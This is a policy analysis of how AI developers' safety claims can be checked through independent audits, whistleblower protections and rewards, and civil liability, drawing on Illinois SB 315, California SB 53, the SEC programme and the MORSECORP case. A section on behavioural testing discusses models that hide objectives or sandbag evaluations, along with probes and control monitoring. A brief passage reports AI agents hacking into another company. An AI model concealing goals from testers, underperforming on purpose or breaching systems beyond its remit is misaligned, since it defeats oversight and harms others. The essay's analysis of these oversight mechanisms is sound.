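"Frontier AI Auditing" recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for all developers of frontier models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. The difference matters a great deal for a safety-threshold claim. At AAL-1, auditors accept most of what the company tells them, so they may correct a developer that is honest but too optimistic, but will probably miss one that is lying. At AAL-2, they rerun a sample of the developer's own tests and look for cherry-picked results. They also check that the model they examined is the one in use, which is the closest equivalent to testing the Volkswagens on the road.

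Brundage and colleagues guess, with what they call very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year.

### Illinois's audit duty

Illinois is the first American state to require independent audits of leading AI developers, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The bill passed the House 110–0 and the Senate 52–5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Legislators delayed the start from 2027 to 2028. Amendments responding to concerns from Anthropic and others clarified auditors' qualifications and the protection of company secrets, according to a local news report, *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*.

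The text that the Illinois General Assembly passed sets these terms:

- From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer if that is later, a developer must hire an auditor every year.
- The auditor must be competent and have access to experts in the safety of frontier models. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not tie payment to the results.
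- The auditor gets all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may make it read them on site and may restrict note-taking and copying.
- The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes and explains any material deviations, assesses internal controls, and discloses its methods and conflicts of interest.
- Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General.

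The audit covers compliance with a whole section of the Act, including the duty to follow the safety framework and the ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Read literally, the Act therefore requires the auditor to consider whether the developer's claims about safety thresholds were false or misleading. But the Act sets no outside standard for how dangerous a model may be.

Illinois has adopted little of what changed auditors' behaviour in Gujarat:

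| | Gujarat's new system | Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | Researchers, at random | The developer |
| Who pays | A central pool, at a fixed rate | The developer, regardless of the results |
| Who checks the auditor | Engineering colleges repeat a fifth of readings | Nobody, under the Act |
| Reward for accuracy | A bonus in the second year | None |

The ban on payment by results removes the most direct pressure, but an auditor who wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient. The Act also sets no penalty for an auditor who signs a false report, although other laws might. Illinois may benefit from auditors' concern for their reputations. Duflo and colleagues note that when a few well-known firms dominate auditing, each has more reputation to lose. But they add that American experience suggests reputation does not ensure honest reports without oversight.

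The state may also learn less than the auditor does. The Attorney General can ask to see the report, but the Act allows the developer to redact that copy too, for example to protect trade secrets or security. The developer must explain the redactions and keep the unredacted report for as long as the model is in use plus five years. An investigator with the power to demand records could presumably obtain the unredacted report, but would first need a reason to demand it.

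The legislature could fix much of this by building on a charge that already exists. Under the Act, large developers pay their share of the cost of administering it. The emergency management agency could add auditors' fees to that charge and assign the auditors itself. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where auditors need time to learn a client's business, as they surely do with AI. If five developers each had an AAL-2 audit at $1 million, and a second team fully repeated one of the five, chosen at random, the total would be $6 million, or $1.2 million per developer.

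### Outside reviews so far

Until 2028, outside review in the United States depends mainly on developers' goodwill. In 2025 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models and broadly agreed that the risk was very low. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first AAL-1 audits. Outside experts also reviewed the safety work behind gpt-oss, a family of models whose weights OpenAI released publicly. The same year, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models.

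METR's review went further than most outside testing because it examined the developer's argument as well as the model. According to Brundage and colleagues, most evaluators at the end of 2025 had only the access that ordinary users get. They worked under confidential contracts, and developers could influence what they examined, when they examined it and what they published. Some developers did not even name their evaluators. Few reviews covered how a company made decisions, and developers often updated their systems without arranging a new review.

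In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) still described the evidence from such voluntary access as overwhelmingly behavioural, meaning it comes from watching what a model does. They think it cannot support some of the most important safety claims, however good the tests are.

### What behavioural tests cannot establish

A test can show that a model has a dangerous capability, because one success is enough, but it is much harder to show that a model lacks a hidden objective. A model that hides its objective whenever it is tested produces the same record as a model that never had one. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a model has a hidden objective. If tests expose half of such models, a clean result lowers the chance to about 5 percent. If tests expose none of them, a clean result leaves it at 10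 percent.

Claims that a model is below a threshold face the same problem, because the model might deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. Auditors have more options here, since they can test a version without safeguards or train the model further on the task to draw out what it can do. These methods make a low score more informative, though they do not prove that the capability is absent.

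Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim fragile if independent parties cannot reproduce the check, or if the claim is stronger than the evidence supports. They reviewed 21 laws, guidelines and other governance documents, and concluded that many call for evidence that outside auditors lack the access to verify. That count is open to argument because they had to judge what access each document implies and checked only four of the 21 against the original legal text. The basic point about hidden objectives does not depend on the count.

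They would keep behavioural tests, have the law say what such tests can establish, and add evidence from inside the model. In their proposed pilot, a developer makes a specific claim, such as that its model reliably refuses to give detailed help with making bioweapons, and supports it in three ways:

- A probe, a simple statistical tool that reads the model's internal activity, predicts whether a prompt calls for refusal.
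- The developer alters the internal components that seem to produce refusals and checks that refusals fall.
- A comparison from before and after safety training shows that the mechanism appeared during that training.

An outside verifier repeats the work in a secure computing environment, with passing scores fixed in advance, and publishes the outcome even if the claim fails. Seth and Sankarapu cite experiments in which probes caught 95 to 99 percent of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1 percent of honest ones. They also cite a contest in which teams with tools for studying a model's internals did better at finding a hidden objective than a team without access to the data. Because the teams differed in both access and tools, it is unclear from the contest how much the tools helped.

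Seth and Sankarapu answer five objections in their paper. One is that better tests and structured safety arguments are enough, as they are in aviation. They reply that engineers understand how aircraft fail and can define the conditions in which aircraft will fly, but nobody can yet do this for frontier AI. Another objection is that better access would solve the problem. They reply that auditors with full access would still need reliable methods for interpreting what they found.

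Other critics doubt the methods themselves, because tools for reading a model's internals are immature and a probe may give the right answer for the wrong reason. They worry that an auditor could replace one weak form of assurance with another that only looks more scientific. Seth and Sankarapu, who consider this the strongest objection, answer that the pilot is voluntary and that agreement between three kinds of evidence is harder to fake than any one kind. If the pilot fails, they think governments should demand less ambitious claims. They also concede that the full method was not practical for the largest models in May 2026.

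The remaining objection comes from work on AI control, which aims to limit the harm a model could do even if it had bad objectives, for example by restricting its permissions and monitoring its actions. Seth and Sankarapu reply that control addresses a different question. They are right, but a legislator can often choose which question to ask. Instead of claiming that the model has no hidden objectives, a developer could make a narrower claim that an auditor can check today, such as that its monitoring stopped 98 of 100 realistic attempts by an outside team to make the model cause harm.

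Despite the limits of behavioural tests, auditors can still use logs and interviews to determine whether the developer followed its own framework.

### Few auditors and many secrets

An AI auditor needs expertise in testing models, computer security and corporate governance, and sometimes in biology or nuclear weapons. Few organisations have all of these, so Brundage and colleagues expect a lead auditor to hire specialists and take responsibility for the whole report. Requiring independence shrinks the pool further, because many experts used to work for AI companies or own shares in them. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the developer they audit. They would still let recent employees help with narrow technical tasks, and would have everyone involved disclose their interests.

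Audits also create security risks. Thieves have stolen research secrets from at least two leading AI companies, and every auditor with deep access gives them another target. Lawyers and bankers handle a similar risk when one company considers buying another, often by using separate rooms or computer systems and a small team that takes no part in decisions where the information would create a conflict of interest. AI auditors can similarly work on the developer's premises. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have also tried software and hardware that let an evaluator test a model without either side seeing the other's secrets, but only on small systems.

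If a developer lets an auditor read documents on site but forbids copies and notes, as Illinois allows, this secrecy may prevent a second auditor from repeating the work. Gujarat's colleges could return to the same chimney, but an AI company's files and models may change within weeks. If a fingerprinted archive, of the kind that inspectors would need, held everything the first auditor saw, a second auditor could check the work without the secrets leaving the developer's premises.

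## Protecting and paying insiders who report

An auditor can miss a bad result that nobody logged, but the employee who ran the test knows about it. Whistleblowers can therefore raise the detection probability p where inspectors and auditors are weakest. They usually learn of wrongdoing through their ordinary work, without extra effort, but they can lose their jobs, their shares and sometimes their careers for reporting it. A legislature can reduce that loss by protecting whistleblowers, or make up for it by paying them.

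### The choices in a whistleblower law

Suppose a contractor tests a model's biology skills, and a manager leaves the worst result out of the published report. A law that covers only employees would not protect the contractor for reporting the omission, even though developers often use contractors for this kind of testing.

The law also has to define what people may report. If it covers only violations, a contractor who notices an omission must first work out whether it broke a rule. Covering serious dangers as well lets people report hazards that no rule forbids, which matters in AI because the field has few rules.

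It also matters whom the insider tells. A manager may correct the report within a day, but may also be the person who falsified it. A regulator can demand the records. If the regulator does nothing, a journalist may still publish the story, though without the power to demand records.

Legislators often require only that a whistleblower reasonably believe the report, so a contractor who turns out to be mistaken can still be protected. Few people see the whole of a company, and if the law protected only accurate reports, many people who were right would stay silent because they couldn't be certain.

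Protection usually includes a right to sue over dismissal or other retaliation. Employers rarely admit to firing someone for reporting, so these lawsuits depend heavily on which side has to prove the motive.

The last choice is whether to pay insiders who report. In a qui tam suit, a private person sues on the government's behalf for a share of the money recovered. Under the federal False Claims Act, which covers fraud against the government, that share is 15 to 30 percent. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, brings its own cases and pays informants 10 to 30 percent of what it collects.

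### Who exposes corporate fraud

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009), the best-known study of how frauds come to light, examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. The researchers read about 800 news articles on each case to find who first brought it to light. Employees exposed 17 percent of the cases, auditors 10 percent and the SEC 7 percent. The employee share may be too low, because the researchers credited the press with any story that came from a secret tip.

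To test whether money motivates employees to report fraud, Dyck and colleagues compared healthcare with other industries. The government pays for much of American healthcare, so employees there have more chances to earn rewards through qui tam suits. Employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in healthcare and 14 percent elsewhere. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for regulation and for how hierarchical an industry's companies were. Weak lawsuits, meaning those that courts dismissed or that settled for under $3 million, were also less common in healthcare, so there was no sign that rewards had led to many bad claims. But the detailed analysis covered only 27 employee whistleblowers, and healthcare may differ from other industries in ways the researchers did not measure.

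Of the whistleblowers whose names became public, 82 percent said that their employer had fired them, forced them out or significantly changed their duties. Three who won qui tam suits received $35 million, $35 million and $70 million, but such suits took five to ten years. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 gave employees of listed companies new protection, but Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that it led more of them to come forward. Their data end only two years later, so this is weak evidence that protection is ineffective in general.

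These figures describe only the frauds that somebody found. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) uses the collapse of the audit firm Arthur Andersen after the Enron scandal to estimate how many stay hidden. Andersen's former clients faced new auditors and suspicious journalists and investors. If, for example, this scrutiny exposed old frauds at 3 percent of them, while ordinary scrutiny exposed old frauds at 1 percent of other companies, then ordinary scrutiny caught at most a third of the frauds, assuming both groups had cheated equally often. It may have caught fewer, because even close scrutiny misses some.

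With the real data, Dyck and colleagues put the ceiling at about 33 percent, with a 95 percent interval of 24 to 45 percent. They estimated that about 10 percent of large listed companies commit securities fraud in an average year. The method works only if Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies before the collapse, and earlier accounting research supports that assumption. "Fraud" here also includes cases that companies settled without a court finding of intent to deceive.

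The two studies allow a rough estimate of how much rewards could raise p. Suppose that ordinary scrutiny exposes 33 out of 100 frauds and that employees without rewards account for 14 percent of those 33, or about five. If rewards raised their share to 41 percent and everyone else found as many as before, employees would expose about 20 and the total would reach about 48. The smallest penalty that cancels a $200 million gain would then fall from about $600 million to about $417 million. This estimate is generous, since some of the extra 15 frauds would probably have come out anyway.

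Rewards can also deter future fraud. In *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?*, Leder-Luis studied whistleblower suits over false bills to Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people. He estimates that settlements worth $1.9 billion saved Medicare nearly $19 billion through deterrence. He chose suits that succeeded, so the average suit probably saves less.

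### The SEC's reward programme

The SEC programme is the more useful model for AI because it applies even when the government has not lost money. Congress created it in 2010. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), it pays people who volunteer original information that leads to sanctions of more than $1 million. The money comes from a fund financed by violators' penalties.

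The SEC pays more for important information and for continued help, and it may pay more to people who also used their company's internal channel. It pays less to people who delayed reporting or took part in the wrongdoing. In fiscal 2025 it cut eight awards for delay and four for involvement. When the maximum award is no more than $5 million and nothing counts against the whistleblower, the SEC normally pays the full 30 percent.

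The payments vary enormously from year to year. Wang (2026), in *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size*, an article for an advocacy outlet, gives these totals:

| Fiscal year | Total awards | People paid |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $600 million | 68 |
| 2024 | $255 million | 47 |
| 2025 | $60 million | 48 |

The SEC denied all 24 whistleblower award claims it decided in the first quarter of fiscal 2026, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*. By August it had awarded $88 million, nearly 90 percent of it to three people, as Wang reported. Its awards for the full year were more than double the previous year's, according to Smoak's *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (2026).

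Future awards could shrink again because they are a share of what the SEC collects. WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) reports that in fiscal 2026 the SEC's enforcement actions fell to 348 and the money it obtained to about $1.1 billion. An employee deciding whether to report cannot know how active the SEC will be when the case ends several years later.

A reward programme also attracts many useless tips. The SEC received about 27,000 tips in fiscal 2025, and two people sent roughly 12,000 of them. It paid about one person for every 300 tips from everybody else, although most awards relate to tips from earlier years. The SEC can permanently bar people who file three or more frivolous award claims, and it barred five people that year.

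### MORSECORP's two scores

MORSECORP, a software company in Massachusetts, worked for the US Army and Air Force. Its contracts required it to protect sensitive information with a standard list of security controls and to report a score showing how many it had in place. The company calculated its own score on a scale from −203 to 110.

*Defense Contractor MORSECORP, Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts, 2025) lists the facts the company admitted. Foley & Lardner (2025) identifies the whistleblower as Kevin Berich, MORSECORP's head of security.

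| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2021 | MORSECORP reports a score of 104 to the Pentagon |
| July 2022 | An outside consultant tells the company that its score is −142 |
| January 2023 | Berich files a qui tam suit against the company and its chief executive |
| March 2023 | The government serves the company with a subpoena about its cybersecurity |
| June 2023 | The company corrects its score |
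| March 2025 | The company settles for $4.6 million |

A whistleblower files a False Claims Act complaint under seal so that the government can investigate before the public learns of the complaint. The Whistleblower Law Collaborative, which represented Berich, says the government investigated in response to his complaint. The government gave notice on 17 March 2025 that it would join the suit to settle it. Berich received $851,000, which Alston & Bird calculate as 18.5 percent of the settlement.

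The company left its old score in the Pentagon's database for 11 months after learning that an outside expert had calculated one 246 points lower. According to Byers, Chao and colleagues (2025), this was the first False Claims Act settlement over a defence contractor's failure to update a self-assessed score after an outsider calculated a lower one. A duty to correct a score is easier to enforce than a duty to get it right initially, because the outside result gives prosecutors a date from which the company knew of the lower score. An AI developer would be in a similar position if an outside evaluator told it that its model was over a threshold and the law required a correction.

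The case also shows why outside assessments need to reach the regulator. The consultant gave the lower score to MORSECORP, but the Pentagon continued to see 104. Automatically sending the Pentagon a copy would have exposed the discrepancy in July 2022 without anyone risking their career.

The Pentagon has since moved towards outside certification through its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which sets security levels for contractors. *Government Contractor Settles FCA Case Over Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Violations* (Ridgway, Simon and colleagues, 2025) links MORSECORP's obligations to this scheme. The Pentagon began adding CMMC to new contracts in November 2025, relying mostly on self-assessment at first, and scheduled wider use of outside assessors from November 2026.

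Berich could sue because the government had paid MORSECORP relying on its promises. An AI developer's employee could do the same only if the developer sold to the government and its false safety claim mattered to the government's decision to pay, so a false claim to the public would not be enough by itself.

### What California's SB 53 protects

California's SB 53 contains no reward, but it does extend protection. What people may report depends on their job:

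| | Covered employee | Other employee | Contractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation of SB 53, including a false safety claim | Protected | Protected | Not protected |
| Catastrophic danger that breaks no law | Protected | Not protected | Not protected |
| Anonymous internal channel | Guaranteed | Unclear | Not guaranteed |

A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that this definition could cover a few members of a safety team or a large share of the company. The text the California Legislature passed counts the theft of a model's weights as a critical safety incident if the theft causes loss of property, so information-security staff have a good argument that the law covers them, though a court may have to decide.

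For safety-threshold claims, the most important protection is the one that covers all employees. California already protects people who report violations of law, so any employee with reasonable cause to believe that a developer has made an unlawful false statement can report it to the Attorney General, even if the belief turns out to be wrong. LawAI describes this as employees' first chance to correct companies' statements about their safety frameworks under legal protection, although only to the authorities or inside the company. SB 53 does not explicitly protect disclosure to the press, even in an emergency.

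Legislators removed whistleblower protection for contractors shortly before the final vote. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists this among the changes made to meet opponents' concerns. A contractor who works full-time for one developer over a long period might persuade a court to treat them as an employee, but an outside evaluator probably could not.

SB 53 is stronger on what happens after retaliation. A covered employee must first show that the report probably contributed to the dismissal or other punishment. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the report. A judge can order temporary relief before trial and must consider whether the retaliation would deter other employees from reporting. An appeal does not suspend the order. Employees who win can recover damages and legal costs, as Latham &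 Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) explains.

The state's own penalty for retaliation is only $10,000, a trivial sum for a large developer, so the main deterrent is the employee's lawsuit. A suit could cost the developer a lot if the employee has lost valuable shares, but only an employee willing to spend years in court would bring one.

Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns. Employees who use it get monthly updates on the investigation. The company's officers and directors see the reports and responses at least quarterly, except those that accuse them. A director who has seen a report cannot plausibly claim ignorance of its contents, which helps to prove that a later false statement was made knowingly.

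The channel may not keep reporters anonymous. If only eight people knew about a test, a manager can guess who reported it, and LawAI notes that the law does not explicitly forbid the company from trying to identify them. The law also lets employees use the channel in good faith but protects them from retaliation only if they had reasonable cause for their belief, so someone who reports an honest hunch could be identified and have no protection.

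### The charge that the protection is an illusion

Critics say SB 53 protects employees less than it appears to. The San Francisco Public Press reported in December 2025 that the law protects employees only if the problem has already caused injury or death, or if they can predict a catastrophe. Tracy Rosenberg of the campaign group Oakland Privacy told the paper that an employee would need "a crystal ball".

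The paper overstated its case. The law protects a covered employee who reasonably believes that the developer's activities "pose" a specific and substantial danger, so nobody has to be hurt first. Most of the listed critical safety incidents require actual harm, but the list determines which employees are covered and doesn't limit what they may report. Employees outside safety roles can also report violations.

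The narrower criticism, that SB 53 covers too few dangers, is sound. A danger counts only if it meets the law's definition of catastrophic, and few employees could confidently judge whether one incident might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. The definition excludes a model that might kill 40 people and a cyberattack that a human directs. In New York, according to LawAI, a significant danger to one person can be enough. An article in Tech Policy Press made a similar criticism, approving of the secure channel and the duty to tell employees their rights but objecting to the limits on who may report and what they may report.

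Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, replied that protecting reports about practices that may be legal was a bold step. But the San Francisco Public Press answered that federal laws on aviation, cars and railways already protected such reports, and covered contractors too. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, defended the limits by arguing that if too many people had protection, more of them would abuse it and expose trade secrets.

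Gandhi's concern is weaker because SB 53 protects reports to managers and public authorities, not leaks to the press, and California exempts covered employees' reports from its public-records law. Extending the protection to contractors would let more people report to the Attorney General without letting any of them publish a secret. The healthcare evidence also gives little support to the idea that treating whistleblowers generously produces many weak cases, though it concerns lawsuits rather than tips.

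### Illinois, New York, the EU and Congress

Illinois restored many of the whistleblower protections that California removed. Its SB 315 forbids retaliation against employees, contractors and affiliates who report safety concerns or violations, and requires anonymous internal reporting channels, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026).

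Before legislators settled the final text of New York's RAISE Act, the San Francisco Public Press reported that it relied on the state's existing whistleblower law. That law protects people who reasonably believe they have seen a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

The European Union's 2019 Whistleblower Directive protects a wider range of people, including contractors, job applicants, shareholders, people who help a whistleblower, and relatives who could suffer retaliation at work. LawAI considers the protection for relatives important in the San Francisco area, where both members of a couple often work in AI. The directive also protects public disclosure in some cases, such as when the public is in imminent danger. The AI Act applies the directive to reports of violations of the Act.

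A bipartisan group in Congress introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect employees and contractors who report violations of federal law involving AI, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger.

| | Contractors | Dangers that break no law | Reward | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | No | Catastrophic ones, for covered employees | No | In force since 1 January 2026 |
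| Illinois | Yes | Yes | No | Signed; Act takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| New York | Yes | Substantial and specific ones | No | General law in force; RAISE Act from 1 January 2027 |
| European Union | Yes | Limited; the directive mainly covers breaches of EU law | No | In force; covers AI Act breaches since 2 August 2026 |
| Federal bill | Yes | Substantial and specific ones | No | Apparently not enacted |

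In July 2026, Crowell & Moring thought federal AI legislation was unlikely in the near term. Until Congress acts, a contractor's protection may depend on which state's employment law applies. From January, two people who test the same model, one in San Francisco and one in Chicago, could have quite different rights.

### What AI insiders have disclosed

The most prominent disclosures since 2024 have concerned secrecy and company culture. William Saunders, a safety researcher, resigned from OpenAI in February 2024. That June, he and 12 other current or former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which asked companies to stop punishing people who raise concerns.

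Saunders told a Senate hearing in September 2024 that departing OpenAI staff had faced losing all their equity unless they signed an agreement not to criticise the company. The agreement also barred them from telling anyone they had signed it. After press reports revealed these terms in May 2024, OpenAI released former employees from them and said it would not take back their vested equity. Publicity brought about this change quickly, at a time when no AI-specific law protected the people who spoke.

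The hearing may have had less effect on legislation. Later the same month, Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have protected contractors and advisers. The experts he then convened recommended covering employees, contractors and third parties, but SB 53 left out contractors and third parties. It does forbid contracts that prevent a covered employee from making a protected report. This should stop a developer from using an exit agreement to block such a report, but it may not stop an agreement that only punishes public criticism.

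The San Francisco Public Press found that insiders who signed the letter or testified had kept working, but it also cited a *Washington Post* investigation of whistleblowers at Meta, some of whom faced years of unemployment and financial hardship.

None of these disclosures proved that a developer had made a false claim about a particular threshold, so we can learn little from them about how well whistleblowers would detect one. SB 53 may eventually provide better evidence, because from 1 January 2027 it requires the Attorney General to publish a yearly report on the disclosures from covered employees that the office has reviewed, with identifying details removed.

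### Rewards where no public money is lost

A false claim about a safety threshold may cost the government nothing, so there may be no recovered money to share with the whistleblower. California could instead pay whistleblowers from penalties, as the SEC does, but SB 53's penalties are too small for this to work.

Suppose an engineer expects reporting to cost $2 million in lost pay and shares, and sees a 40 percent chance that the state will prove the case and collect. To offset that loss on average, the reward must be at least $5 million ($2 million ÷ 0.40). SB 53's largest fine is $1 million per violation, so a 30 percent reward would be $300,000 per violation, and the state would have to prove 17 violations at the maximum fine to reach $5 million. A single maximum fine would not qualify for a reward under the SEC's rules, which require sanctions of more than $1 million. If the penalty were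 $800 million, as in the earlier example with p at 25 percent, less than 1 percent of it would cover the reward.

If the engineer has to wait five years for the reward and discounts future money at 10 percent a year, the amount needed rises from $5 million to about $8 million. Better legal protection would reduce the amount needed. If it cut the engineer's expected loss from $2 million to $500,000, a promptly paid reward of $1.25 million would be enough. A state that cannot afford large rewards can therefore get part of the same effect from fast court orders and real anonymity.

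Tying rewards to penalties can also leave the reports most valuable for safety unrewarded, because a report that arrives before release and leads the developer to fix the problem may produce no penalty. The SEC describes a whistleblower who greatly advanced an investigation but received no payment because the agency had collected nothing when it made its decision. An AI authority could offer a fixed award, say $3 million, whenever a report leads to the correction of a materially false threshold claim. It could fund the awards with a yearly charge on all large developers, so that payment would not depend on winning a case.

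A fixed award also gives insiders less reason to wait. Under a percentage scheme, someone who notices a small falsehood may earn more by reporting it after it has grown. The authority could reduce the award for each month of unreasonable delay. It should not exclude everyone who took part in the misconduct, since the person who ran a misleading test may be the only one who can explain it. The SEC's practice of paying participants less seems better.

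The legislature would also have to decide who can act if the Attorney General does nothing. Under the False Claims Act, a whistleblower can usually continue the suit without the government. California's Private Attorneys General Act already gives workers a similar power in cases where the state has lost no money, letting them sue for civil penalties over labour violations and keep a share. A version for AI would raise p when the state lacks staff, but it would put technical disputes and sensitive material before more courts. Filing under seal, as Berich did, would give the state time to remove dangerous details and dismiss weak cases.

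An inspection that follows a tip can expose the person who gave it, especially in a team of eight. An authority that already inspects randomly chosen claims could mix in the tip-led inspections without telling developers which are which. A manager asked for the test logs would then have less reason to look for an informant.

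## Using civil liability

Civil liability lets other people act even if the authority that receives a whistleblower's report does nothing. Anyone a model has harmed can sue its developer, and state attorneys general can sue over deceptive claims under consumer laws that predate AI. But a private plaintiff usually needs an injury to sue, and a developer can make false claims about a safety threshold for years before they hurt anyone.

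### What a plaintiff must prove

Florida used five legal theories when it sued OpenAI in June 2026:

| Theory | What the plaintiff must show | Does it require a misleading claim? |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The defendant owed a duty of care, fell short of it and so caused harm | No |
| Product liability | A product's design, manufacture or warnings were defective, and the defect caused harm | No |
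| Misrepresentation | The plaintiff relied on a false statement of an important fact and lost by it; for fraud, the speaker also knew it was false or didn't care | Yes |
| Consumer protection | In Florida, a deceptive act is one likely to mislead a reasonable consumer, to the consumer's detriment | For deception, yes, though an omission can be enough |
| Public nuisance | The defendant unreasonably interfered with something the whole public is entitled to, such as health or safety | No |

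Misrepresentation is the legal theory closest to a false-statement penalty, but it protects only people who relied on the statement. Victims of a weapon built with a model's help have probably never read the developer's safety framework, so they would have to argue negligence or product liability instead.

A lawsuit can raise the detection probability p because each side can demand the other's documents and question its staff under oath before trial. Later plaintiffs can use what earlier ones uncovered. For example, the *Complaint* (2026) that the Florida Attorney General's Office filed against OpenAI contains extracts from a deposition of the company's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and from the diary of its president, Greg Brockman, which became evidence in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

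States can often demand documents without suing first. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, hacked into another AI company. Alabama then subpoenaed OpenAI's records under the state's deceptive-practices law (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). A coalition of attorneys general also told OpenAI to preserve its documents and to stop the tests behind the breach until it could run them safely (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

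Damages for victims rise with the harm, so they have no fixed ceiling like the $1 million per violation in California's SB 53. Consumer-protection penalties depend instead on the number of violations. Florida can collect up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, and a violation is wilful if the company should have known that its conduct was deceptive. To cancel the $200 million gain in the earlier example, the state would need 20,000 violations if proof were certain and 80,000 if p were 25 percent. Florida says ChatGPT has millions of users there, so the state could reach those numbers if a court counts every misled user as a violation, but not if it counts each misleading advertisement once.

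Courts can also order a company to change its conduct. Florida wants a judge to stop OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe, as EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* notes. For a self-assessment regime, an order to correct a false claim may be more useful than a fine, because the correction reaches people who still rely on the claim.

### When liability works better than regulation

The economist Steven Shavell compared liability with regulation in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Liability works better when the firm knows more than the regulator about its risks and precautions, because the firm can choose the precautions. It is also usually cheaper to run, since courts act only after something goes wrong. Regulation works better when the firm could not pay for all the harm it might cause, or when it would probably escape a lawsuit because the harm spreads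 thinly over many people, takes years to appear or is hard to trace.

AI developers know far more about their models than any regulator does, which favours liability over regulation. Liability also looks workable when a chatbot gives one user dangerous advice, because the chat log records what happened and a large developer can afford to pay. It looks less workable for a catastrophe, because investigators might never learn which model helped an attacker, and the damage could exceed everything the developer owns.

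Shavell concluded that society should often use both regulation and liability. In a companion paper the same year, he found that the regulator can then set a less strict minimum standard than it would need without liability, because the threat of lawsuits leads many firms to exceed the minimum.

### A firm worth 100 and a harm of 1,000

Lawyers call a defendant "judgment proof" if it cannot pay what a court orders. Shavell worked out the consequences in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Suppose a firm has 100 in assets left after paying for its precautions, and an accident would cause harm of 1,000. The firm is liable for any accident, even if it was careful, but it can pay at most 100.

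| Spending on care | Chance of an accident | Total expected cost | Expected cost to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 100 | 10 |
| 2 | 7% | 72 | 9 |
| 15 | 4% | 55 | 19 |
| 40 | 3% | 70 | 43 |

The total expected cost is lowest when the firm spends 15, but the firm does best by spending 2, because an accident would cost it only 100. Spending 15 would be better for the firm only if it had more than about 433 to lose.

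The firm may also take on work that nobody should do. If a project earns the firm 30 before these costs, the firm expects to gain 21, while the expected loss to society as a whole is 42.

A negligence rule helps somewhat. Suppose courts hold a firm liable only if it spent less than 15 on care. Spending 15 then removes the threat of liability instead of just reducing it. That makes it worthwhile for any firm with more than about 186 to lose, but the firm worth 100 still spends 2.

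The leading AI developers have enough money at stake to take most lawsuits seriously, but no company could pay for the damage from a pandemic. A smaller developer, or a subsidiary with few assets of its own, could be judgment proof (unable to pay what a court awards) after a much smaller disaster.

### How a safety claim can help or hurt its author

Sometimes a company is liable only because of what it promised. In 1930 a man named Baxter bought a new Ford in Washington state. Ford's printed material promised that the windscreen would not fly or shatter under the hardest impact. A few months later, a pebble from a passing car broke the glass, and Baxter lost an eye.

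The trial judge kept the printed material out of evidence and ruled for Ford. In 1932 the Washington Supreme Court reversed, holding that buyers may rely on a manufacturer's statements about something they cannot easily check. Baxter won the second trial. Ford had offered evidence that nobody made better glass, but in 1934 the court ruled that this did not matter, and neither would an honest belief that the claim was true. Ford should not have made the promise without knowing it was correct.

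Under the rule in Baxter's case, a developer that sincerely called its model safe could still have to compensate a user who relied on the claim and was injured. SB 53 is more lenient, since it excuses a wrong statement that was honest and reasonable.

A published safety framework can also serve as evidence of how much care is reasonable. A developer that followed a demanding framework can show the jury what it did. If the developer skipped a promised test, the plaintiff can argue that it knew the test was needed. American courts usually let juries consider a company's own rules without treating them as the legal standard, because otherwise the company with the strictest rules would face the most liability.

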